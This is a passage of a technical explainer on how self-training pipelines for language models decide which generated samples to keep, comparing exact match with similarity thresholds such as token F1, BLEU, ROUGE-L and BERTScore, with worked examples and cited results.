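# Similarity Thresholds Instead of Exact Match for Accepting Self-Generated Training Data

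## How self-training decides which outputs to keep

Self-training means improving a language model by training it on its own outputs. The model answers a set of prompts, a rule selects some of the answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the selected ones. Developers do this because good human-written answers are expensive, while a model can generate thousands. Many of the model's answers are bad, and training on all of them would mostly teach it its own mistakes, so the outcome depends heavily on the selection rule.

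Self-training can keep a solution to a maths problem if its final number matches the known answer. Summaries, translations and explanations have no single right wording, so requiring an exact match would throw away nearly every good one. The usual substitute is a similarity score, which measures how much wording the output shares with an answer already known to be good. A program keeps the output if the score reaches some threshold.

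### The loop

Each output that a model generates for a prompt is a *sample*. A *reference* is a text that serves as a good answer to the prompt, written by a person or by a stronger model. One round of self-training then has four steps:

1. Draw several samples for each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score each sample, typically by comparing it with the reference.
3. Accept or reject each sample on the basis of its score. The test at this step is the *acceptance rule*.
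4. Fine-tune the model on the accepted samples, which means continuing its training with the prompt as input and the accepted sample as the output to imitate.

The updated model then generates a new set of samples and the round starts again. The share of samples that pass step 3 is the *yield*. The rule can pass a bad sample, which is a *false accept*, or reject a good one, which is a *false reject*. A false accept goes into the training data, while a false reject usually wastes only the computing time spent generating it. But if the rule rejects every good sample for a prompt, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

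Self-training dates back at least to the 1960s. Its use for reasoning in language models took shape with *STaR*, in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer matched the one in the dataset, fine-tuned on what they had kept, and repeated this until performance levelled off. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model to avoid overfitting. They didn't check the reasoning itself, because the method assumes that reasoning that ends in a right answer is generally better than reasoning that ends in a wrong one.

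STaR took only the model's most probable output for each problem, so problems the model got wrong would have contributed no training data. For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%. A model thirty times larger, fine-tuned to give the answer directly, scored 73.0%.

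Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied the loop to machine translation, where many outputs can be right. They scored samples with a *reward model*, a model trained on human preferences to score outputs, and kept those above a threshold, which they raised from one fine-tuning step to the next. The score did not measure word overlap, and the reward model did not use a reference translation.

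Later that year, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) returned to tasks with a right-or-wrong check in *Beyond Human Data*, using a simplified version of ReST they called ReST-EM. They drew 32 samples for each competition maths problem and 64 for each programming problem. They accepted maths solutions with the correct final answer and programs that passed the test cases, but kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't fill the training set. Fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 models on these solutions worked substantially better than fine-tuning on human-written ones. The maths results improved over several rounds, but on programming most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds made the model worse.

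Singh and colleagues also tried STaR's hints in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. These were false accepts under the strictest kind of rule.

### The same decision as a reward

In reinforcement learning a model generates an output, receives a number as its reward, and undergoes training that makes high-reward outputs more likely. An acceptance rule fits into this directly, with a reward of 1 for an accepted sample and 0 for a rejected one. Zelikman and colleagues spelled out the connection. Let $x_i$ be a problem and $y_i$ its correct answer, and let the model $M$ produce reasoning $\hat r_i$ followed by an answer $\hat y_i$. The total expected reward is

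$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient, the direction in which to change the model so that $J$ rises, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

A rejected sample contributes zero to the sum, while an accepted one contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is what fine-tuning on that sample would compute. Filtering followed by fine-tuning is therefore an approximate form of reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. It is approximate because STaR takes several training steps on the same batch of samples and generates them without randomness.

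*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that, with a 0/1 reward, fine-tuning on accepted samples maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the probability that the model now gives to a sample divided by the probability that the generating model gave to it. The two sides are equal only at $u = 1$. If the model generated the samples itself, the bound is tight at the start of a round and loosens as training changes the model, which is an argument for drawing fresh samples often. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, fine-tuning on correct samples from the current model did about as well early in training as fine-tuning on correct samples from the initial model, and clearly better later.

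*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. For each prompt GRPO draws a group of $G$ samples, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes how far each reward lies from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

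Training makes samples with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how much the model may change. PPO, an older method, needs a second model of comparable size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which is why developers often run it with many more samples per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

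The original experiments took their rewards from a reward model, but a 0/1 rule works in the same formula. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, sets the reward to 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and to 0 otherwise. If the rule accepts two of eight samples, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted sample has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the rule accepts none or all of the eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt affects training only through GRPO's general pull towards the starting model.

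The plain filter leaves rejected samples out of training, whereas GRPO trains the model to make them less likely, as long as some other sample in the group passed. Wrongly rejecting a good answer therefore does more harm under GRPO.

It is unclear how much the negative samples help. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, a method that trains only on positively rewarded samples, and found RAFT competitive. Most of GRPO's advantage came from dropping prompts on which every sample had failed. That result concerns reasoning tasks, where the check is fairly reliable. There is some reason to expect the filter to work well with a noisier check too, since it never penalises a good answer that the check misjudged.

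### Four ways to compare a sample with a reference

Write $y$ for the sample, $y^*$ for the reference, and $|y|$ and $|y^*|$ for their lengths in words.

**Exact match** is 1 if the two texts are identical after light normalisation and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{EM}(y, y^*) = \mathbb{1}\big(\mathrm{norm}(y) = \mathrm{norm}(y^*)\big).$$

Normalisation removes differences that don't matter. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" when comparing answers in *SQuAD*, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer is a short stretch of a given passage. Self-training on maths problems compares only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can take any form.

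The other three are *overlap metrics*: they measure how many words or word sequences two texts share. **Token F1**, which Rajpurkar and colleagues used alongside exact match, treats each text as a bag of tokens (words, for present purposes). Let $m$ be the number of tokens in common, counting a repeated token as often as it occurs in both texts. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|y^*|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

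$P$ is the precision, the share of the sample that also occurs in the reference. $R$ is the recall, the share of the reference that the sample covers. Their harmonic mean $F_1$ is high only if both are high. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" match perfectly. This hardly matters for answers of two or three words.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) developed **BLEU** as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from 1 to 4. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the sample's n-grams that also occur in a reference, but BLEU credits each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in any one reference. If the sample is "the" repeated seven times and the reference is "the cat is on the mat", this limit lowers the one-word precision from 7/7 to 2/7.

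Precision alone also favours very short outputs: the two words "of the" score perfectly against any reference that contains them. Recall would be the natural remedy, but BLEU allows for several references at once, and a translation that used every synonym found in all of them would be a bad one. Papineni and colleagues used a brevity penalty instead:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac14 \log p_n\Big), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y| > |y^*| \\ e^{\,1-|y^*|/|y|} & \text{if } |y| \le |y^*| \end{cases}$$

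If there are several references, the penalty uses the one closest in length to the sample. The exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product, so the score is zero if any of them is zero.

Papineni and colleagues knew this but expected it almost never to happen, because they added up the n-gram counts over a whole test corpus before computing BLEU. They cautioned that scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgement, and an acceptance rule has to score samples one at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that BLEU against a single reference is often near zero for open-ended text, even when the output is good.

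**ROUGE-L** uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts, $\mathrm{LCS}(y, y^*)$: the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision and recall follow as before:

$$P = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(y,y^*)|}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(y,y^*)|}{|y^*|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

ROUGE-L is stricter than token F1 because it takes word order into account, and more lenient than BLEU because the shared words don't have to be adjacent.

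### One pair by hand

If the reference is "the meeting was moved to friday" and the sample is "the meeting is now on friday", most readers would accept the sample as a paraphrase. Both texts have six words.

The two texts are not identical, so exact match is 0. They share the words "the", "meeting" and "friday" in the same order, so their longest common subsequence has three words. Each text has six words, so ROUGE-L precision and recall are both 3/6, and F1 is 0.5. Token F1 is also 0.5 if it counts articles. The SQuAD convention removes "the" from both texts, which leaves two shared words out of five and an F1 of 0.4.

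For BLEU, the one-word precision is 3/6. The sample contains five two-word sequences, of which only "the meeting" occurs in the reference, so the two-word precision is 1/5. No three-word sequence matches, nor does any four-word sequence. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1, and the score is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 1 \cdot \left(\tfrac36 \cdot \tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac04 \cdot \tfrac03\right)^{1/4} = 0.$$

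Implementations often avoid such zeros by *smoothing*. One method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction, which turns the four precisions into 4/7, 2/6, 1/5 and 1/4 and the score into about 0.31.

| Measure | Score for the meeting pair |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| Token F1, articles kept | 0.5 |
| Token F1, articles dropped | 0.4 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 |
| BLEU, 1 added to each count | 0.31 |

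A BLEU threshold of 0.2 would accept or reject this sample depending on a software setting, so a threshold means little unless the reader knows which measure it applies to and how the program computes it.

### The acceptance rule as a formula

With any of these measures in the place of $\mathrm{sim}$, the rule is

$$\text{accept } y \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{sim}(y, y^*) \ge t,$$

where $t$ is the *threshold*. If a prompt has several references, token F1 and ROUGE-L can take the best score over all of them, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did for token F1; BLEU already handles several references in its own formula.

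A ROUGE-L F1 threshold of $t = 1$ is equivalent to exact match, because the score reaches 1 only if the common subsequence is as long as both texts, which means they contain the same words in the same order. Token F1 at the same threshold would still accept reordered words. Lowering $t$ admits samples that differ more from the reference, and at $t = 0$ every sample passes. ROUGE-L accepts the meeting sample at any threshold up to 0.5.

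In *ILLUME*, Brack, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) used a similarity threshold to select self-training data. Their model was given an image, a question about it and the answer, and had to explain the answer in words. On one dataset, they generated up to 25 explanations for each case, kept those with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7 against a human-written explanation, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. The meeting sample would have scored below this threshold. Brack and colleagues regarded the rule as a stand-in for a human annotator, useful on benchmarks that already include human explanations. In the intended use, a person picks out the explanations that fit.

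Overlap metrics can also be used to reject outputs that are too similar to existing ones. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had a model generate new instructions and discarded any whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing instruction was 0.7 or more.

In reinforcement learning, the same inequality can supply the 0/1 reward. Alternatively, the similarity score itself can serve as a *graded reward*, without the threshold $t$. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. A sample that scored 0.18 received a higher reward than one that scored 0.10, and neither had to reach a threshold. Such experiments show whether a measure ranks samples usefully, but they give no direct evidence on where a threshold should lie or whether having one is better than having none.

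## Why exact match keeps almost nothing when many answers are right

An exact-match rule accepts a sample only if the model reproduces the reference word for word. This happens often enough to be useful when answers are two or three words long, but practically never when they are two or three sentences long, however good they are.

### The chance of a match

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability that it writes a particular reference $y^*$ of $n$ tokens in response to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it:

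$$p_M(y^* \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_M(y^*_k \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the reference has 40 tokens, roughly two sentences, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The probability that a sample matches the whole reference is $0.5^{40} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13}$. With 32 samples for each of 10,000 such prompts, or 320,000 samples in total, the chance that even one matches its reference is about 3 in 10 million.

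If a short answer, such as a name, has a probability of 0.2 under the model, the chance of at least one match in 32 tries is $1 - 0.8^{32}$, or 99.9%. The next table keeps the probability per token at 0.5 and varies only the length.

| Reference length | One sample matches | At least one of 32 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 25% | 99.99% |
| 5 tokens | 3% | 64% |
| 10 tokens | 0.1% | 3% |
| 20 tokens | 1 in a million | 0.003% |
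| 40 tokens | 9 in 10 trillion | 3 in 100 billion |

Each extra token halves the chance of an exact match. Doubling the number of samples makes up for only one extra token, so drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem.

The figure of 0.5 is generous for small models. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured how well two 3-billion-parameter models predicted the reference answers in Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. Their results correspond to a geometric mean probability per token of about 0.25 before training and about 0.4 after fine-tuning on Alpaca references. A larger model would do better, but even at 0.9 per token it would match a 40-token reference only 1.5% of the time, and a 200-token reference less than once in a billion tries.

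Evidence from machine translation suggests that a model would rarely match a reference exactly even if the reference were worded more naturally. Eikema (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that even a translation model's most likely outputs have so little probability that the top one is "essentially arbitrary". The model spreads its probability over a huge number of wordings, so any single one is rare.

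Normalisation, such as ignoring case and punctuation, doesn't make long answers likely to match either. Even if a thousand variants of the 40-token reference counted as matches, each as probable as the original, the chance of a match would still be about 1 in a billion.

### What the filter leaves behind

If all the references are long, filtering by exact match leaves an empty dataset. Real prompt collections usually mix long and short references, and the result can then be more misleading. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prompts have short answers that the model matches 20% of the time, and the rest have 40-token references. The filter keeps about 3,200 of the 320,000 samples, all from the same 5% of the prompts, so fine-tuning on them would train the model to give short answers but not to explain or summarise. This problem is easy to miss because a 1% yield looks low but workable.

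A milder version of this skew occurs even in maths, where the filter checks only the final answer. *DART-Math* (2024) found that a synthetic dataset built by keeping solutions with the right answer had lost more than half of the hardest problems in the original training set. More sampling would have helped in that case, since models given enough tries reached the right answer on over 99% of a set of test problems. It would not help when an output has to match a long reference exactly.

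The samples that do pass also add little new training data. If the rule compares the whole output, an accepted sample is a copy of the reference, apart from differences that normalisation ignores, and the developer could have fine-tuned on the reference without generating anything. Self-training on maths problems produces new data because the rule checks only the final answer, so each accepted sample can contain a solution that nobody had written down.

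Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, made this division explicit. Let the model write some reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$, with a reward of 1 if $y$ equals the reference and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbb{1}(y = y^*)\big] = \sum_y p_M(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}(y = y^*) = p_M(y^* \mid x, z),$$

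because only one term of the sum survives. There is then no need to sample an answer at all. Their method, VeriFree, generates only the reasoning, appends the reference, and uses the reference's probability as the reward. Training makes the reasoning more likely in proportion to that reward, and also fine-tunes the model on the reference with the same weight. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9%, against 47.0% for one trained with a second model checking the answers.

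That success depended on short answers. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, point out that VeriFree and a similar method had only been tried on datasets with answers of around ten words. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried the same reward on long answers. This reward is the most favourable form of exact match, since it replaces occasional matches with the exact average over every answer the model might give. Even so, neither of their two models improved noticeably at predicting the references on mathematical proofs. On Alpaca, one model got worse, and the other improved far less than it did from ordinary fine-tuning on the references.

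Using the logarithm of the probability avoids the vanishingly small numbers, and with that reward both models did about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but no better. The reasoning, which was the only part of the output that could have been new, shrank from between 84 and 474 tokens to fewer than 20. These experiments tested rewards, not filters, but a filter depends on the same tiny probabilities.

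### Groups in which every sample fails

GRPO discards no samples, but the model can't learn from its failures if every sample in the group gets 0, because every advantage is then 0 too. Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero in this case, so implementations either add a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the advantages exactly zero, as *BV-Blend* (2026) proves, or set them to zero by convention, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does. Training on that prompt then doesn't make any of the bad answers less likely or favour the better ones among them.

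*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these silent groups. If each sample passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ samples is silent when all of them fail or all of them pass, which happens with probability

$$s(p) = (1-p)^G + p^G.$$

At a hit rate of 20%, a group of eight samples has a 17% chance of containing no exact match. At a hit rate of 1%, that chance is 92%, and enlarging the group to 64 lowers it to 53%. For the 40-token reference, it is above 99.9999% even with a group of several thousand.

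By the same analysis, exact match can work with a fairly low hit rate, as long as the rate isn't negligible. When some samples in a group pass and others fail, the squared advantages have the same sum whether one sample passed or half of them did, so a single hit is enough for the prompt to contribute to training.

Some versions of GRPO leave silent groups out of training because those groups carry no signal. DAPO is one of these versions, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic answer checking. With long references and an exact-match reward, DAPO would discard almost every group.

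Silent groups may cause trouble even with short answers if the model is weak. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with groups of five to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared an exact-match reward with two graded rewards based on token F1, a word-overlap score for short answers, and ran each with three random seeds. After at most 180 training steps, the exact-match runs averaged 0.271 on held-out questions, while the runs with graded rewards averaged 0.305 and 0.307. Exact match came last with every seed, even though the evaluation also counted exact matches.

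They propose silent groups as the explanation. They didn't record how many there were, but we can estimate the number roughly from their other figures. At the first measurement in one set of runs, fewer than 5% of the training samples matched exactly. If every question had been equally hard, about 78% of the groups would have contained no match. The real share was probably higher, because matches cluster on the easier questions.

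On multi-step questions, the exact-match models were about as accurate as the other models when they finished, but they failed to finish 23% of the time, compared with 13% and 5% for the others. Under exact match, a finished wrong answer scores 0, the same as an unfinished one, whereas token F1 often gives the finished answer partial credit.

The result is fragile, though. When the runs continued longer, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds. Jayadas and colleagues also acknowledge that larger groups might have solved the problem without a change to the reward.

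Larger models on similar questions showed the reverse. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with PPO, an older method that doesn't rely on group averages. Exact match beat plain token F1 as a reward at both sizes, by 0.422 to 0.391 for the larger model. Under token F1 the model started to avoid answering, and F1 did better than exact match only after Xu and colleagues added penalties for skipping a search or an answer. The answers averaged between two and three words. At that length a capable model often matches the reference, so exact match has few drawbacks.

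### An exact-match reward on software patches

The most direct test of exact match on long outputs comes from software repair. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from public GitHub projects. The model received a problem description and the relevant code, reasoned about the problem, and wrote a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The reference was the patch the project's developers had adopted.

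A response in the wrong format earned −1. Otherwise the reward was the similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1, computed with difflib, a standard Python tool for comparing sequences. For the ablation, Wei and colleagues trained a second model with the same setup but an exact-match reward of 1 if the patches were identical and 0 if they weren't.

They evaluated both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub problems. They told the models which files to edit and had them write one patch per problem. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests, so its resemblance to the reference did not affect the score.

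| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Correct format | Problems repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| GRPO, exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| GRPO, similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |

When training ended after about 1,600 steps, the average exact-match reward was still close to zero. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of real patches, which rarely match exactly even when they fix the same bug. The similarity reward rose faster, and the model trained on it fixed 29 more of the 500 problems than the model trained on exact match, a difference of 5.8 percentage points.

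The format penalty is probably why the exact-match model improved from 5.4% to 29.0%, even if its patches almost never matched. A group with both well-formed and badly formed responses has a spread of rewards even if no patch matches, so GRPO could teach the format. Once nearly every response was well formed, that spread disappeared, but under the similarity reward, better patches still scored higher than worse ones. This would explain why the two models ended up so close on format and further apart on repair.

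Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding similarity may keep the model from exploring patches that work equally well but look different. Their experiment is also limited as evidence for similarity thresholds, because it tested a graded reward with no threshold, and it tested code. Two good answers to an open question may share much less text than two patches to the same few lines usually do. The ablation does establish that exact match can give almost no signal on long outputs, even for a 70-billion-parameter model.

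### Finding out whether exact match is enough

Before replacing exact match, a developer should measure its hit rate on each prompt by drawing perhaps 32 samples for each of a few hundred prompts and recording what share match. The overall average isn't enough, because a handful of easy prompts can produce all the hits, as in the mixed collection above. With GRPO, the corresponding number is the share of groups whose rewards aren't all equal. *SCOPE-RL* defines this share as a measure of usable prompts, and logging it requires no extra samples.

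A prompt with a true hit rate of 9% would produce zero hits in 32 tries about one time in twenty, so that result doesn't prove a prompt is hopeless. The formula from Zhou and colleagues gives a more precise estimate by using the probability the model assigns to the reference, which equals the expected hit rate and can be computed in a single pass over the text. If the model reasons before answering, the developer can average this probability over several pieces of reasoning. The estimate is somewhat too low when the matching rule normalises answers, because it counts only one spelling, but it easily separates a hit rate of 1% from one of 1 in a trillion.

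A low hit rate can mean that the rule rejects good answers or that the model rarely gives any, and only reading some of the rejected samples can show which. In one experiment in *SanSi* (2026), a question-answering model trained with a reward that tolerated extra words wrote answers twice as long as before, and its exact-match score fell from 32.5% to 9.6%. The share of answers that a grader judged correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. In the same experiments, one model answered "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates".

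Such false rejects are common even in maths, where exact match should work best. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept between 86% and 93% of correct maths answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. Fixing these errors raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

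Many of the repairs are easy, starting with normalisation. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 correct maths answers without changing their meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In the default version of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end was enough to get a correct answer rejected. A simple program that cleans up the text and compares it had the highest acceptance rate.

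The next fix is to list aliases, so that "USA" and "United States" both count. The exact-match reward in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) is 1 if the sample, after normalisation, equals any answer in an accepted set. For longer outputs, it often helps to compare only part of the text. The model can be prompted to put its final answer in a marked place, so that the rule can extract that answer and ignore the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the extraction method alone moved scores on a maths benchmark by up to 10 points.

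The rule can be too loose. One of Xin's four checkers treated numbers as equal if they differed by at most one part in ten thousand. It therefore accepted every off-by-one error it judged when the answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

After these repairs, the developer should measure the hit rates again and read another batch of rejected samples. If most prompts get at least occasional hits and most of the rejected samples are wrong, exact match is good enough, and a similarity score would only add false accepts. If the rejected samples are mostly wrong but hits are still rare, the model is too weak for the prompts. The developer then needs easier prompts or more samples, because a looser rule would mostly let in bad answers. A similarity threshold is well justified only when many of the rejected samples are good answers in different words and no list of aliases could cover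 them all.

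## Choosing the similarity measure and the reference texts

Before setting a similarity threshold to replace exact match, a developer has to choose a measure, fix its settings and collect reference texts. The available experiments suggest that the references need the most care. Training runs have succeeded with quite different measures, but poor references have spoiled runs whichever measure was used.

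### What each measure rewards and misses

Token F1 suits answers of a few words, but it is too lenient for long texts, because two passages on the same topic share many words even when they make different points.

BLEU requires shared phrases of up to four words. It suits translation best, because the source text fixes the content and much of the vocabulary, so two good translations often have phrases in common. It is weak at detecting omissions because only the brevity penalty discourages them, so a summary of the right length can miss the main point and lose little of its score.

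ROUGE-L F1 includes recall, so omissions lower the score directly, and it allows gaps between the shared words. Both features suit summaries. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how summary scores depend on the reference, found that 79% of recent summarisation papers use ROUGE. But ROUGE-L penalises reordering, so a summary that gives the same two facts in the opposite order gets credit for roughly one of them.

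All three measures treat "translated" and "translation" as different words. Character n-gram measures avoid this by comparing runs of letters. "Translated" contains eight three-letter runs and "translation" nine, and they share six, so precision is 6/8, recall is 6/9 and F1 is 0.71. The usual version, chrF, averages over runs of one to six characters and gives recall more weight than precision. It works well for languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where words take many endings, but it still scores synonyms such as "moved" and "rescheduled" close to zero. METEOR, another word-based measure, gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word.

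BERTScore replaces the words with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token in its context. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. For each token of the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the sample and then averages the similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos\big(v(y^*_j),\, v(y_i)\big),$$

where $v(\cdot)$ is a token's embedding and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Precision does the same from the sample's side, and F1 combines the two. "Rescheduled" can now earn credit for matching "moved".

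Embeddings can give high similarity scores to texts that merely share a topic. *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems* (2020) gives an example using one embedding per sentence. For "Yesterday, he scored a 94 on his final", the nearest neighbour was a good paraphrase, but the second nearest was "But the child just scored 9 points on the Apgar test", which is about a newborn's health check. To filter out such matches, the paper took the 100 nearest sentences and kept the five with the highest BLEU against the original. An acceptance rule could likewise require a sample to pass an embedding threshold and meet a low minimum for n-gram overlap.

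| Measure | Rewards | Misses | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Shared words in any order | Word order, synonyms | Answers of a few words |
| BLEU | Shared phrases | Omissions, paraphrases | Translation |
| ROUGE-L F1 | Shared words in the same order | Reordered content, synonyms | Summaries |
| chrF | Shared runs of letters | Synonyms | Translation into heavily inflected languages |
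| BERTScore | Words with similar meanings in context | Differences between texts on the same topic | Paraphrases, dialogue |

None of these measures reliably catches a factual error in otherwise matching text.

Dialogue is hard for the word-based measures because two good replies may share no content words. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) therefore used BERTScore F1 as one of four graded rewards for role-play responses. Even BERTScore has little similarity to measure if the reference reply accepts an invitation and the sample politely declines it.

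Embedding rewards date back to at least 2019, when O'Neill and Bollegala trained an image-captioning model using a sentence-similarity model's score as a graded reward (*Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*). The model beat a BLEU-trained one by 6.97 points on one similarity measure and 10.48 on another. Both measures also compare embeddings, so they may favour a model trained on an embedding reward, and the result is weak evidence that the captions were better.

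Word-based measures are fast to compute. Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU as a graded reward in *BLEUBERI*, timed one BLEU implementation at 0.8 milliseconds per example, compared with 39 milliseconds for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. At those speeds, scoring 320,000 samples one at a time would take about four minutes with BLEU and about three and a half hours with the reward model.

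### Settings that change the score

BLEU often needs smoothing to avoid a score of zero on single sentences. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares the many ways of doing this. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) examined the BLEU variants used in research on describing code. It found two that add 1 to the counts of longer word sequences and differ only in whether they also add 1 to the single-word counts. SacreBLEU, a widely used program, instead replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on.

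The choice makes a large difference to the meeting example from earlier:

| Smoothing | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| SacreBLEU's default | 0.18 |
| Add 1 to all counts except single words | 0.30 |
| Add 1 to all counts | 0.31 |

Smoothing matters less for long answers, which usually contain at least one matching four-word sequence.

Tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into words, also changes the score. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same translations with several common tokenisation schemes. On BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, the results differed by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8. Ignoring capitalisation raised one German–English score from 33.0 to 34.2.

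Those figures are for whole test sets, where many small effects average out. An acceptance rule scores one sample at a time, and the effect on a single text can be far larger. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) reports a sentence that scores 25.61 with SacreBLEU's default tokenisation and 10.18 without it. The sentence consists of glosses (written labels for signs), some of which end in an asterisk. The default tokenisation splits off each asterisk as a separate word, so the asterisks match one another. Language models often use asterisks to mark bold text, so a chatbot's answers could gain or lose points in the same way.

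BERTScore has a scale problem of its own. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the scores fall in a much narrower band, so even unrelated sentences may score high. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, deals with this by scoring a million random sentence pairs, taking the average $b$ as a baseline, and rescaling:

$$\hat R = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}.$$

If $b$ were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the samples. It also has almost no effect on a graded reward under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. But a threshold of 0.8 might accept nearly everything on the raw scale and almost nothing on the rescaled one. The baseline also depends on the language and the embedding model, so changing either means setting the threshold again.

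The simplest safeguard is to store the settings with the threshold. SacreBLEU prints a short string that records the treatment of case, the number of references, the smoothing method, the tokenisation and the program version. Post proposed the string so that researchers could compare published scores, and it would work as well for reproducing a filter.

### The limit that length sets

Differences in length put a ceiling on the score, however good the sample is. The common subsequence can't be longer than the shorter text, so

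$$\text{ROUGE-L } F_1 = \frac{2\,|\mathrm{LCS}(y,y^*)|}{|y|+|y^*|} \le \frac{2\min(|y|,|y^*|)}{|y|+|y^*|}.$$

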